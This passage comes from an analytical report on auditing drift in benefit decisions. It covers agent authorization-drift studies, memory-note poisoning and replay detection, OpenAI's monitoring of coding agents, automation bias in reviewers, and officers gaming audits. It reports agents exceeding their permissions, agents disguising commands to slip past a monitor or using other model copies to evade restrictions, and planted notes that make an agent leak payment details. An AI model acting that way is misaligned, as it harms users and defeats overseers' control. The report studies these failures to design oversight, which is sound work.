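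All of these models gave a judgement in response to a prompt. An agent that decides a benefit claim may also search databases, write to doctors and keep notes. It could act improperly while doing so and still reach the same decision as before, which an anchor-case test of approvals would miss.

### Overstepping within a task

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that exceed their permissions without anyone tricking them into it. In one example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email and supplies the contact's details, but the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

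The researchers built 648 tasks, each with an acceptable way to finish and a tempting shortcut. Results from permitted steps contained details that made an unauthorised step look useful, but no instruction to take it. A program then compared the agent's actions with a list of forbidden ones. The list covered four kinds of overreach:

- using data beyond what the task permits
- using a tool the agent has no permission to use
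- widening the task beyond what the user requested
- carrying on after the work should have ended.

Across 13 models, the share of runs with at least one violation ranged from 3 to 61 percent. Models that completed more tasks generally committed violations more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92 percent of its runs and committed violations in 57 percent. Llama 4 Maverick committed violations in only 3 percent, but it completed just 27 percent, so its low rate is not very reassuring. The violations were usually unnecessary, since in 86 percent of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished the task without a violation.

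These rates don't estimate what happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents. They also tested each task in eight runs and accepted it automatically only if the agent took a forbidden step in at least two. Half of these trial runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which later had the highest rate, so the selection probably inflated its score. When a person checked 20 of the finished tasks, the acceptable route was workable in only 70 percent of them.

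Each model's violation rate varied by less than 2 points between repeated runs. That looks more like a constant bias, so most of this isn't drift by this report's definition. If an update raised the rate on the same tasks, that would be drift, and an agency could test for it with the paired method by counting violations instead of approvals.

The timing of violations within a task suggests where to put checks. Agents that took too much data mostly did so in the first half, while those that widened the task or carried on too long typically did so 60 to 80 percent of the way through. A benefits agency might therefore limit which files an agent can open at the start, and have it confirm near the end that the claim is complete. However, heavier control can make an agent much less likely to finish its task. When Cao and colleagues used a framework in which the agent plans its steps before carrying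 them out, one model's violation rate fell from 61 to 8 percent, but the share of its violation-free runs that completed the task also fell, from 94 to 23 percent.

Long tasks may also go wrong because information gets lost between steps. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) propose measuring how strongly each message in an exchange still shapes the next, but they have not yet tested whether this measure detects faults.

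### Changes that build up in memory

Many agents store notes from earlier tasks and retrieve them later. A wrong note can change how an agent treats every similar case from then on, even if its model stays the same. For example, after one unusual claim, an agent might note that back injuries need two medical reports, and then require two for every later back injury claim. This would be drift in the full sense, unlike overstepping within a single task.

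Anchor cases can detect drift caused by an agent's notes only if the agency handles the notes correctly. If the agency deletes them before the test, it removes the cause of the drift, so the test misses it. If it lets the agent keep notes from the test, the agent may later retrieve its own earlier answers. The agency can avoid both problems by copying the agent with its current notes, running the anchor cases on the copy, and then discarding the copy.

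Once a test has found a change, the reviewer needs to know which note caused it. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, describe a way to find out by replaying the task:

1. Return the agent to the state it was in just before an action.
2. Let it continue with all of the notes it had retrieved.
3. Return to the same state, rewrite one note to remove the suspect instruction, and let the agent continue again.
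4. Check whether the action changed, an attack or rule violation disappeared, or a failed task succeeded.
5. Repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result.

The method tests what a note does, which can differ from how suspicious it looks. In the researchers' illustration, an airline-booking agent retrieves five notes. One looks odd but is harmless, while another that looks routine causes the agent to send the payment details to an attacker.

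Replaying every note takes too long while an agent is working, so Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict the results of the replays. They tested it on three collections of tasks, mostly with notes that an attacker had planted. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the smaller model found 55 to 73 percent of the notes that had caused drift, while wrongly flagging 10 percent of harmless notes. The best general-purpose model they compared it with found 40 to 56 percent.

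Most flags would still be false. In the hardest collection, about 41 notes in every 1,000 had caused drift. The detector would find 23 of them and wrongly flag 96 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. An ordinary benefits agent probably has fewer harmful notes than these collections, which would lower the share of correct flags further. An agency auditing finished decisions doesn't need to hurry, so it could run the full replays on the notes behind any changed anchor case.

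### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

The largest published example of routine checks on working agents comes from OpenAI, which uses agents to write software internally. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system as of March. After an agent finishes a session, another AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, checks the agent's actions and written reasoning for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sends suspicious cases to a person.

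Over five months, the system examined tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, fewer than one per 10,000 sessions, and none at the highest level. OpenAI's examples included agents that disguised commands to get past a monitor or called other copies of a model to get around a restriction.

The low alert rate doesn't show how often agents misbehaved, because it leaves out any misbehavior the monitor missed. The monitor was also one of OpenAI's own models, so it may have shared some blind spots with the agents it checked.

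Like the Social Security Administration's Insight program, this system checks individual pieces of work. It would become a drift audit if OpenAI also tested whether the alert rate changed between versions of an agent. OpenAI would have to run the same monitor on both versions' sessions, since a new monitor could raise the rate even if the agent's behavior hadn't changed. A monitor that learned from its own past alerts would be even harder to use as a fixed standard.

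OpenAI has since expanded the system. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. People respond to the findings. OpenAI also tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which serve much the same purpose as Kaplan's known doses.

Outside researchers have checked how much of the agents' work the earlier system covered. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe a three-week test of the system as it existed on or before July 21. One tester worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the other for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR estimated coverage at roughly 75 to 94 percent, whereas OpenAI had given a figure of 99.9 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR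 and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI's figure was for coding agents, so the two figures may not be for exactly the same work.

The difference matters for an audit because the missing sessions are unlikely to be a random sample. If they came mostly from unusual set-ups, the monitor could have missed a kind of behaviour that was rare everywhere else. The researchers also found new weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

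## Reviewing a flag without simply accepting it

Someone has to decide which flags are true, whether they concern officers or AI agents. The earlier estimates of false alarms assumed that a reviewer who reads the files will get this right, but experiments with people who check a machine's output suggest that reviewers often get it wrong.

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked, takes two forms in an audit. A reviewer can confirm a wrong flag (an error of commission), for example by reading a steady officer's files until something in them looks lenient. A reviewer can also treat a decision as sound because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both errors among people who monitor automated systems.

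### Confirming a wrong flag

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 multiple-choice questions about food benefits. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had set in advance how many suggestions were wrong. On the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers, the control group got 38 percent right, while caseworkers who saw the wrong suggestion got about 19 percent right. On easy questions, which most people could answer unaided, accuracy fell from 75 percent to about 30 percent, though only four of the 35 questions were easy.

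The caseworkers also couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. But they had no documents to check its suggestions against, so a reviewer with the claimant's file open should do better.

Borderline cases may be harder to review, because the file doesn't show which decision is right. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people picked candidates to interview from sets of five résumés. Names and club memberships signalled each candidate's race, but the work histories were about equally good, so the résumés gave people no strong reason to disagree with a recommendation. People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or even-handed ones. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time.

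Some studies find much less automation bias. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also used experts this way, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. This is encouraging for an audit whose reviewers are senior colleagues.

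Experience can help people resist false flags, but not reliably. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false AI flags strongly affected inexperienced readers of brain scans. They rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with its false flags. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, however, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. Practice at the exact task may matter more than years in the job.

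### Trusting an unflagged decision

There is less evidence on errors of omission. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers went along with the AI in 70 percent of the cases where it missed an abnormality. This figure probably overstates the bias, because readers were much less accurate without the AI and would have missed some of these abnormalities anyway.

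In an audit, the problem is often simpler because nobody opens the unflagged files. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated checks on American food-benefit cases before payment. The simulated AI flagged discrepancies in the documents but couldn't flag income applicants hadn't reported. Checking the flags alone brought 19 of the 27 jurisdictions with payment error rates of at least 6 percent below that level. Checking the flags and then searching unflagged cases brought 26 below it.

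These numbers depend on assumptions, such as that the AI flags 80 percent of the errors it can detect. When Chohlas-Wood varied the kinds of error the AI could detect, flags alone worked in between 14 and all 27 jurisdictions. An agency that reads only flagged files can't know whether flags alone work in its own case.

### Dismissing a correct flag

A reviewer who has seen many false flags may start dismissing true ones as well. Suppose 28 of 100 flags are true, as in the control chart example, and the reviewer confirms half of the true flags and a tenth of the false ones. The reviewer then confirms 14 true flags and about 7 false ones, and dismisses 14 cases of real drift.

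People do reject good advice. The Los Angeles caseworkers answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly even when their chatbot was always right. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. When the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. They were no more likely to follow a fair AI than a discriminatory one. The discriminatory AI still shifted their choices against women and Italian applicants, so distrusting the AI in general didn't protect them from its bias.

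The evidence that false flags cause people to dismiss true ones is weaker. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were all wrong for some workers and all right for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. The caseworkers also agreed with the chatbot about equally often whatever its quality. These sessions were short, though, and months of mostly false flags could have a stronger effect.

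### Why the confirmation rate says so little

A manager may want to judge the audit by the share of flags that reviewers confirm. Take 100 flags again, of which 28 are true, and a reviewer who confirms 95 percent of true flags and 60 percent of false ones. Compare this with a better audit, in which 72 of 100 flags are true, and a careful reviewer who confirms 95 percent of true flags but only 5 percent of false ones:

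| | Weak audit, credulous reviewer | Better audit, careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| True flags confirmed | 26.6 of 28 | 68.4 of 72 |
| False flags confirmed | 43.2 of 72 | 1.4 of 28 |
| All flags confirmed | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Share of confirmed flags that are wrong | 62% | 2% |

Both reviewers confirm about 70 flags. In general:

*confirmation rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b*

Here s is the share of flags that are true, a is the share of true flags that the reviewer confirms, and b is the share of false flags that the reviewer confirms. The manager observes only the overall confirmation rate. With the credulous reviewer, that rate would be 60 percent even if every flag were false.

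A second reviewer who sees the same flag doesn't solve this. In the ultrasound study, agreement between readers rose from 26 to 72 percent with the AI. Some of that rise reflects better readings, but readers who follow the same mistaken output also agree with each other.

### A safer way to review

The following procedure has five safeguards. If the flags lead reviewers to 120 files a month, and checking only the flagged point takes five minutes per file, this check takes 10 hours a month.

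The reviewer decides the claim from the file and records a verdict before the software shows the flag and the officer's decision. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) supports this order. People worked on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's answers raised their accuracy by 17 points where the model was right but produced no significant gain where it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers showed less sign of over-reliance.

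Those people also did 25 points worse on the questions the model had right, so the reviewer should see the flag eventually. Some reviewers will then change a correct verdict to a wrong one. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification on their own before they saw an AI's advice. Members of the general public switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0 percent, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so at a rate of 3.9 percent. These rates are low compared with the caseworkers' losses, but the tasks were very different.

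Reading a whole file might take 15 minutes instead of five, which raises the monthly review time from 10 hours to 30. It also gives the reviewer a chance to notice facts missing from the database. Such facts explained many of the puzzling bail decisions in Harris County.

**A flag should include the reason for it.** A reviewer who sees only "unusual approval" has nothing to check. A useful flag would read, "This officer used to require two medical reports for back injuries and now accepts one," and would link to the relevant pages.

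*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant of this kind with 66 law students. The students looked for legal defects in debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. Half of the reviews used an assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the passages behind it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26 percent faster, and they caught most of its mistakes. The comparison group had no assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the quotations.

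The kind of reason given for a flag affects whether reviewers simply accept it. Gaudeul and colleagues showed the professionals in their study how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and this didn't make them favour the fair AI. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations of a model's reasoning increased over-reliance, while evidence that people could check reduced it. To provide such evidence, an agency has to pay for software that finds the right passages. Its reviewers may then read only those passages, which is another reason to have them judge the file first.

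**Adding unflagged files at random keeps the reviewer from knowing which files were flagged.** If every file in the pile has a flag, hiding the flags achieves little. With unflagged files mixed in, the reviewer has to judge each file before knowing whether it was flagged. Unflagged files are also the only way to find out what the audit misses. Suppose the agency adds 40 a month, which takes 10 hours of review. If the reviewer finds that 5 percent of a year's sample of 480 were wrongly decided, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. In an agency that decides 200,000 claims a month, 5 percent would be roughly 10,000 wrong decisions each month that no flag had caught.

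Random checks are practical in benefits work. Federal and state teams already review a random sample of unemployment insurance decisions every quarter, as Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*.

**The agency can test reviewers by planting files with known answers.** Experts first agree on the right decision for some old claims, and the agency then attaches true flags to some and false flags to others. Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell these files from ordinary ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends using known-wrong cases for training, which would give reviewers the feedback that the professionals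 in Gaudeul's study said they lacked.

Planted files reveal a and b in the formula above, so the agency can work out the share of flags that are true:

*s = (confirmation rate − b) / (a − b) = (0.698 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.28*

The estimate is sensitive to errors in b when the reviewer is credulous. With 12 planted files a month, half of them with false flags, the agency gets 72 tests of b in a year, and the standard error is about 6 points. If it measured b as 0.55 instead of 0.60, it would conclude that 37 percent of flags were true, and at 0.65 it would conclude that 16 percent were. For the careful reviewer, a 5-point error in b would change the estimate by only about 2 points.

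Reading 12 planted files takes the reviewer three hours a month, and preparing them takes longer. If two experts each spend half an hour on every file, preparation adds 12 hours. The agency also needs new files regularly so that reviewers don't come to recognise the old ones.

The agency should measure each reviewer by recording their verdict before and after the flag appears, the time they took, and how they did on planted files. Seniority and confidence are not good substitutes for these measurements. Beck and colleagues found that people's attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than demographics did. Sceptics missed fewer of the AI's errors but also rejected more correct figures, so choosing only sceptics as reviewers would have a drawback. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference.

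Managers should not rely on whether reviewers like the software. Most of Insight's users rated its flags accurate, but that didn't establish how many errors they missed. In Colorado, unemployment adjudicators gave high ratings to an AI tool that suggested questions for claimants and employers. Its questions were better than those in past records, but in a randomised trial by Magesh and colleagues, the tool improved neither quality nor speed compared with adjudicators working alone. An audit needs the same comparison, so some reviewers should decide a share of the files without seeing a flag. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends such blind baselines for recruitment, and measures of how serious the remaining errors are.

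The design of the review form can also affect reviewers' decisions. When Beck and colleagues required people to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, people rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. Overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. But if dismissing a flag takes a written explanation and confirming it takes one click, some reviewers will probably confirm flags to save effort. Both verdicts should require the same short explanation, and managers shouldn't penalise reviewers whose dismissals slow down the queue. In the EU, scoring named reviewers may count as staff monitoring, which carries the legal duties described earlier.

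Together, these safeguards raise the reviewer's workload from 10 hours a month to 43 and take another 12 hours of the experts' time. An agency that can't spare that time would do better to review a random third of its flags properly than to rush through all of them. Although it would find less of the drift, it would know how far to trust its findings.

### When the flags concern AI agents

Reviewers of AI agents have many more flags to check. If one agent decides 200,000 claims a month and the audit flags 1 percent of them, reviewers receive 2,000 files. At 15 minutes each, those files take 500 hours, which is more than three people's full-time work. But copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistake, so the agency can group similar flags and have a person read a random sample from each group. The sample has to be random because a reviewer who reads only the most striking example may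 wrongly confirm the whole group.

An agent also keeps working during the review. At 200,000 claims a month, it decides about 70 more in the 15 minutes that a person spends on one file. During a week-long review, an officer makes a few dozen more doubtful decisions, but an agent could make thousands. The agency therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for when a flag puts similar decisions on hold. Holds triggered by false flags make claimants wait longer for their money.

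An agent's records are also harder to read. A benefits specialist can decide a claim from its file, but may not be able to tell from a log of database queries whether the agent had permission to run them. The reviewer needs to see the agent's permissions alongside the log, and sometimes needs help from a technical colleague. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, since research cited by Worledge and colleagues shows that a language model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. A better check is to replay the claim without the suspect note or document, as described earlier.

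Given the volume, many organisations will want another AI model to do the reviewing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that AI judges checking AI-written clinical notes were poor at noticing what the notes had left out. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, but none made detection good enough to use on individual notes. An AI reviewer with this weakness could confirm that every statement in an agent's summary appears in the claimant's file, yet miss that the summary omits a doctor's letter.

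Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and each of two AI reviewers independently catches 80 percent. Together they miss four. But if 50 of the errors come from a blind spot that both reviewers share with the agent, they miss those 50 and two of the other 50. People can reveal such a blind spot by planting errors in sessions, provided they plant omissions as well as false statements, and an AI reviewer can work through thousands of these sessions cheaply. People still need to read a random sample of the sessions the AI reviewer has passed, because nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of.

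## How those who are monitored change their behaviour

An officer who learns that software checks her decisions may change how she works. She may read files more closely and make fewer mistakes. She may make as many mistakes as before, but of a kind that the audit rarely catches. Or she may alter the records that the software analyses. Any of these can stop the software from flagging her decisions, so a manager who only counts flags can't tell which one happened.

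### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

Professional tennis provides the best field evidence that people under review improve but also swap one kind of error for another. From 2006, players at many top tournaments could challenge an umpire's line call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that calculates where the ball landed to within a few millimetres, then upheld or overturned the call, and the crowd saw the result on a large screen.

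*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025) compared 109 men's tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye was already recording the earlier matches for broadcasters, so the researchers could count the umpires' mistakes in both periods. Before the change, umpires were wrong on 13.9 percent of balls that landed within 100 mm of a line.

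That rate then fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 8 percent. After adjustment for the type of point and match, the margin of error runs from a 2.5-point fall to a 0.3-point rise, so the overall improvement could be chance. But the average hides changes in opposite directions:

| | Mistake rate before | Change with review |
|---|---|---|
| Serves, 20–100 mm from the line | 9.1% | −1.7 points |
| Other shots, 20–100 mm | 8.0% | −2.0 points |
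| Serves, within 20 mm | 31.9% | +7.3 points |
| Other shots, within 20 mm | 32.5% | −3.1 points (could be chance) |

Umpires made fewer mistakes on balls that landed a little way from the line, probably because they paid more attention. On the closest serves, their mistake rate rose by 22.9 percent. Umpires know roughly where a serve will land and were probably already watching as closely as they could, so trying harder could do little to improve their calls.

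After the change, umpires called 49 percent of balls within 20 mm of the line "in", up from 42.8 percent, although the share that really were in stayed about the same. Mistakes on balls that landed just out rose by 34 percent, while mistakes on balls that landed just in became less common.

The likely reason is that the two mistakes had different consequences. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, play continues, and a successful challenge gives the point to the right player. If the umpire wrongly calls it out, play stops and the rally cannot resume. The umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, often with an angry player nearby.

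Almog and colleagues estimated the size of this penalty with a model in which attention takes effort. They used the earlier matches to estimate how much effort attention took, then calculated the extra penalty that would explain the later calls. In the model, a correct call is worth 1 to the umpire and an uncorrected mistake is worth 0. The estimated value of a wrong "out" call that Hawk-Eye overturns is −0.374, so the loss relative to a correct call rises from 1 to 1.374. The paper therefore concludes that umpires cared 37 percent more about such errors. But players challenged only about 45 percent of wrong "out" calls, so the average loss across all of them rises by 0.45 × 0.374, or about 17 percent.

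Nobody had told the umpires to call more balls in, and the men's tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess them in these years. The shift took more than a year to develop fully and was clearest in the early rounds, which tend to have less skilled umpires. The study's main weakness is that it has almost no later matches without review for comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time.

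The final decisions were still better overall, because players could have the worst calls corrected. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) that the study measures how good the umpires were, not the final decisions. A drift audit that samples finished decisions corrects only a few of them, so its effect on decisions depends much more on how officers respond.

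### Baseball umpires and the cameras

In the 2000s, Major League Baseball installed QuesTec, a camera system for grading umpires, in some stadiums but not others. The same umpires worked in both, so their calls can be compared with and without monitoring, a comparison that tennis lacks. A called strike favours the pitcher. A pitch that misses the official strike zone is a "ball", and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

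*Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) found that umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers of a different race or ethnicity, but mainly where umpires faced little scrutiny. The difference disappeared in stadiums with monitoring cameras, at decisive moments and in front of large crowds. If this is right, monitoring changed umpires' calls only while they were being watched.

The finding is fragile, however. *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* (Tainsky, Mills and Winfree, 2012) analysed nearly 8.3 million pitches from 1997 to 2008 and found mixed results. The camera effect appeared when the model gave each pitcher a separate baseline for each kind of stadium, but vanished when each pitcher had a single baseline. Some of the groups were also tiny. From 2004 to 2008, Black umpires judged only about 2,550 pitches by Black pitchers.

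Parsons and colleagues also found that pitchers who expected bias threw more pitches over the middle of the plate, where the umpire had less room for judgement. Similarly, lawyers may send fuller medical evidence to a benefits officer they know to be strict. Her approval rate could then look normal because her cases are stronger than her colleagues', which is another reason to adjust for case mix.

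More recent seasons show how an overall accuracy rate can hide a shift in errors. In 2025 the league tightened the standard it used to grade umpires. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports that their overall accuracy reached a record 92.83 percent, but their accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 percentage points. About 68 percent of the pitches they judge are outside the zone, so a gain of only 0.8 points there offsets the 1.7-point fall inside it. Umpires could therefore raise their overall accuracy by calling more balls, and pitchers complained that they were losing strikes.

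In 2026 the league let players challenge calls, as in tennis. A league official quoted by Bleacher Report said umpires were 93.5 percent accurate during the season, up from 92.7 percent at the same stage of 2025. Fear of public correction may have helped, but umpires may also have learned from talking to the system's operator during games (Deseret News, 2026). They also seem to have called fewer strikes. Early in the season, walks had risen from 8.4 to 9.6 percent of batters' turns (Fox News, 2026), though the league had also redefined the strike zone.

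*Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports that the system overturned 54 percent of challenged calls over the whole season. Players mostly challenge calls they think are wrong, so this doesn't mean umpires are wrong about half the time. The same caution applies to the share of benefit decisions that get overturned on appeal.

### How far this applies to casework

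Hawk-Eye is nearly always right, so for a tennis umpire, trying to avoid corrections is nearly the same as trying to be right. The umpire also learns the answer within seconds and has no information about where the ball landed that Hawk-Eye lacks. A benefits officer may wait months for a flag. The flag may be wrong, and she may have information about the claimant that the software lacks, so she can learn to avoid flags without learning to make better decisions.

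We can learn little about benefits, lending or hiring from the size of the tennis effects. The direction of the effects probably does apply there, since it requires only that one kind of error cause the decision-maker more trouble than another. Almog gives the example of a bail judge who may release fewer defendants if an algorithm can overrule the judge for releasing dangerous ones.

Suppose an agency audits approvals but not refusals, and an officer decides 100 borderline claims, half of which are valid:

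| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong refusals | 15 | 25 |
| All errors | 30 | 33 |

The agency would report that errors had nearly halved, even though the officer was making more of them. To detect this, reviewers need to sample refusals as well as approvals and report the two error rates separately.

An agency could also test for the shift directly by auditing approvals in a random half of its offices and refusals in the other half. It would tell staff which type of decision was being audited in their office and give everyone the same anchor cases. If the offices with audited approvals became stricter than the others, the audit would be the likely cause.

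### Loan officers who changed the inputs

The best evidence of manipulation comes from a large European bank that had tried to remove human judgement from consumer lending. A program rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected anyone whose rating was worse than a cut-off. Loan officers could not override the result, but they typed in the applicant's income, costs, assets and debts. If the program rejected the application, they could change the figures and try again.

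*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 loan applications handled by 5,634 officers between May 2008 and June 2010. Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary, which depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked the officers against each other at least once a week.

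In one case, an officer entered an applicant's debts as €23,000 and his monthly income as €1,900. The rating was 12, one step short of the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then corrected the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

To find out whether this was common, Berg and colleagues used a change in the rules. The cut-off was 14 until the end of 2008, when the bank tightened it to 11 because of the financial crisis without lowering the officers' targets. If officers were only correcting typing errors, the number of attempts should not depend on where the cut-off was. In fact, the jump in attempts moved with it:

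| | First rating just passes | First rating just fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 14 | 2.09 attempts | 3.23 attempts |
| Cut-off at 11 | 1.93 attempts | 2.76 attempts |

This doesn't quite prove manipulation, because an honest officer might recheck the figures only when an application fails. The default rates are more convincing. If the later figures were honest corrections, borrowers with the same final rating should be about equally risky, however many attempts they needed. At the old cut-off, 7.09 percent of borrowers with a final rating of 14 defaulted within a year after one or two attempts, compared with 12.15 percent after more than two. At a rating of 12, safely inside the cut-off, the difference was only about half a percentage point. The same pattern appeared at the new cut-off, where the rates were 7.83 and 10.11 percent.

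Other details also suggest manipulation. Loans were more likely to default when the officer had made the changes quickly, and when the changes had reduced the applicant's debts or costs. An officer needs a document to add income but can reduce debts just by leaving some out. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the published version of Berg and colleagues' study, concludes that manipulation was widespread and lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers who were performing poorly manipulated more towards the end of the year, which is consistent with targets also causing the month-end pattern in American mortgage lending.

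An ordinary drift audit would have missed this, because it compares each decision with the facts on file, and after the edits those facts justified the loan. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. The researchers could see the earlier ones because a single risk-management system had stored them all. Most officers didn't know about that system, and the bank had rarely used it.

With such a log, an auditor can compare how often each officer edits figures to move an application over the cut-off. Suppose 40 of an officer's applications first score just below the cut-off, and her colleagues move 10 percent of such applications over it. At their rate she would be expected to move four, with a standard error of √(40 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 1.9. If she moves 12, she is more than four standard errors above that expected number. When most officers manipulate the figures, as at this bank,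 a comparison with colleagues won't reveal it. The auditor should then compare edits to applications that first scored just below the cut-off with edits to those just above it, and check how often loans that needed several attempts default.

### Deciding as the model predicts

Officers can also satisfy an audit without altering the records, by deciding each case as they expect the audit's model to predict. This conformity can remove the exceptions that make a human decision-maker useful. An officer who notices that a claimant cannot hold a pen may still refuse the claim, because the model would predict a refusal and the officer would have to explain an approval.

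Suppose an officer decides 200 claims a month and departs from the model's prediction in 20 of them. She is right in 12 of the 20, where she relies on a fact that the database lacks, and wrong in the other eight. If she starts to follow the prediction every time, she corrects eight mistakes and makes 12 new ones. The audit stops flagging her and her consistency looks perfect, but four more claimants a month get the wrong decision.

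Conformity would help if officers' exceptions were more often wrong than right. This may be so, since most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Before an agency discourages exceptions, it therefore needs to know how good they are, and reviewers can find out by reading a sample of the files.

No study in this report measured conformity among officials under a drift audit, but two experiments suggest that pressure to conform is real. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted a classic test in which people hear others' answers before giving their own. Among 165 participants, an AI model that showed its reasoning shifted moral decisions about as much as a human majority did.

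The experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) is closer to an audit, because the AI predicted what the participants would do. They could take both boxes or only the second. The first held a guaranteed reward. The second held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The prediction had already been made, so taking both boxes would always add the first box's reward. Some people gave up that reward anyway, as if their choice had to match the AI's prediction. An officer who believes that a model can predict her decisions might feel a similar pressure to match it, though her job and her claimants give her reasons to resist that players of a small cash game don't have.

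Anchor cases can test whether officers are conforming to the model if some of the cases contain a decisive fact that the model doesn't use. If officers acted on such facts before the audit began and ignore them a year later, the audit has probably made them worse at their jobs. A sudden drop in how often officers depart from the model is a warning sign that is easier to check, but it could also mean that their decisions vary less at random.

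### Defences, and the right to know the standard

Random checks make manipulation riskier. If an officer falsifies 20 files a year and reviewers check 5 percent of all files, the chance that they open at least one of hers is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If they recognise a falsification only half the time, the chance that they detect at least one is 40 percent. The European bank already checked the documents behind a random sample of loans, and its officers still manipulated the ratings. A debt that an officer has left out may leave no document to check, so reviewers would have to consult an independent source, such as a credit register or the applicant.

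Using several measures makes it harder to look good without deciding well. An officer can lower her wrong approvals by refusing more people, but reviewers can notice this if they also count wrong refusals. But each extra measure adds false alarms, so a few measures are better than a long list, provided that gaming one makes another worse.

A log of edits is probably the best defence against changed inputs. It should record each earlier value, the time of the change and the reason for it. Officers may then work out on paper which figures will clear the cut-off before they type anything, which would leave only one attempt in the log. The agency would then have to look for an unusual number of cases just above the cut-off and compare the facts recorded in those cases with outside sources.

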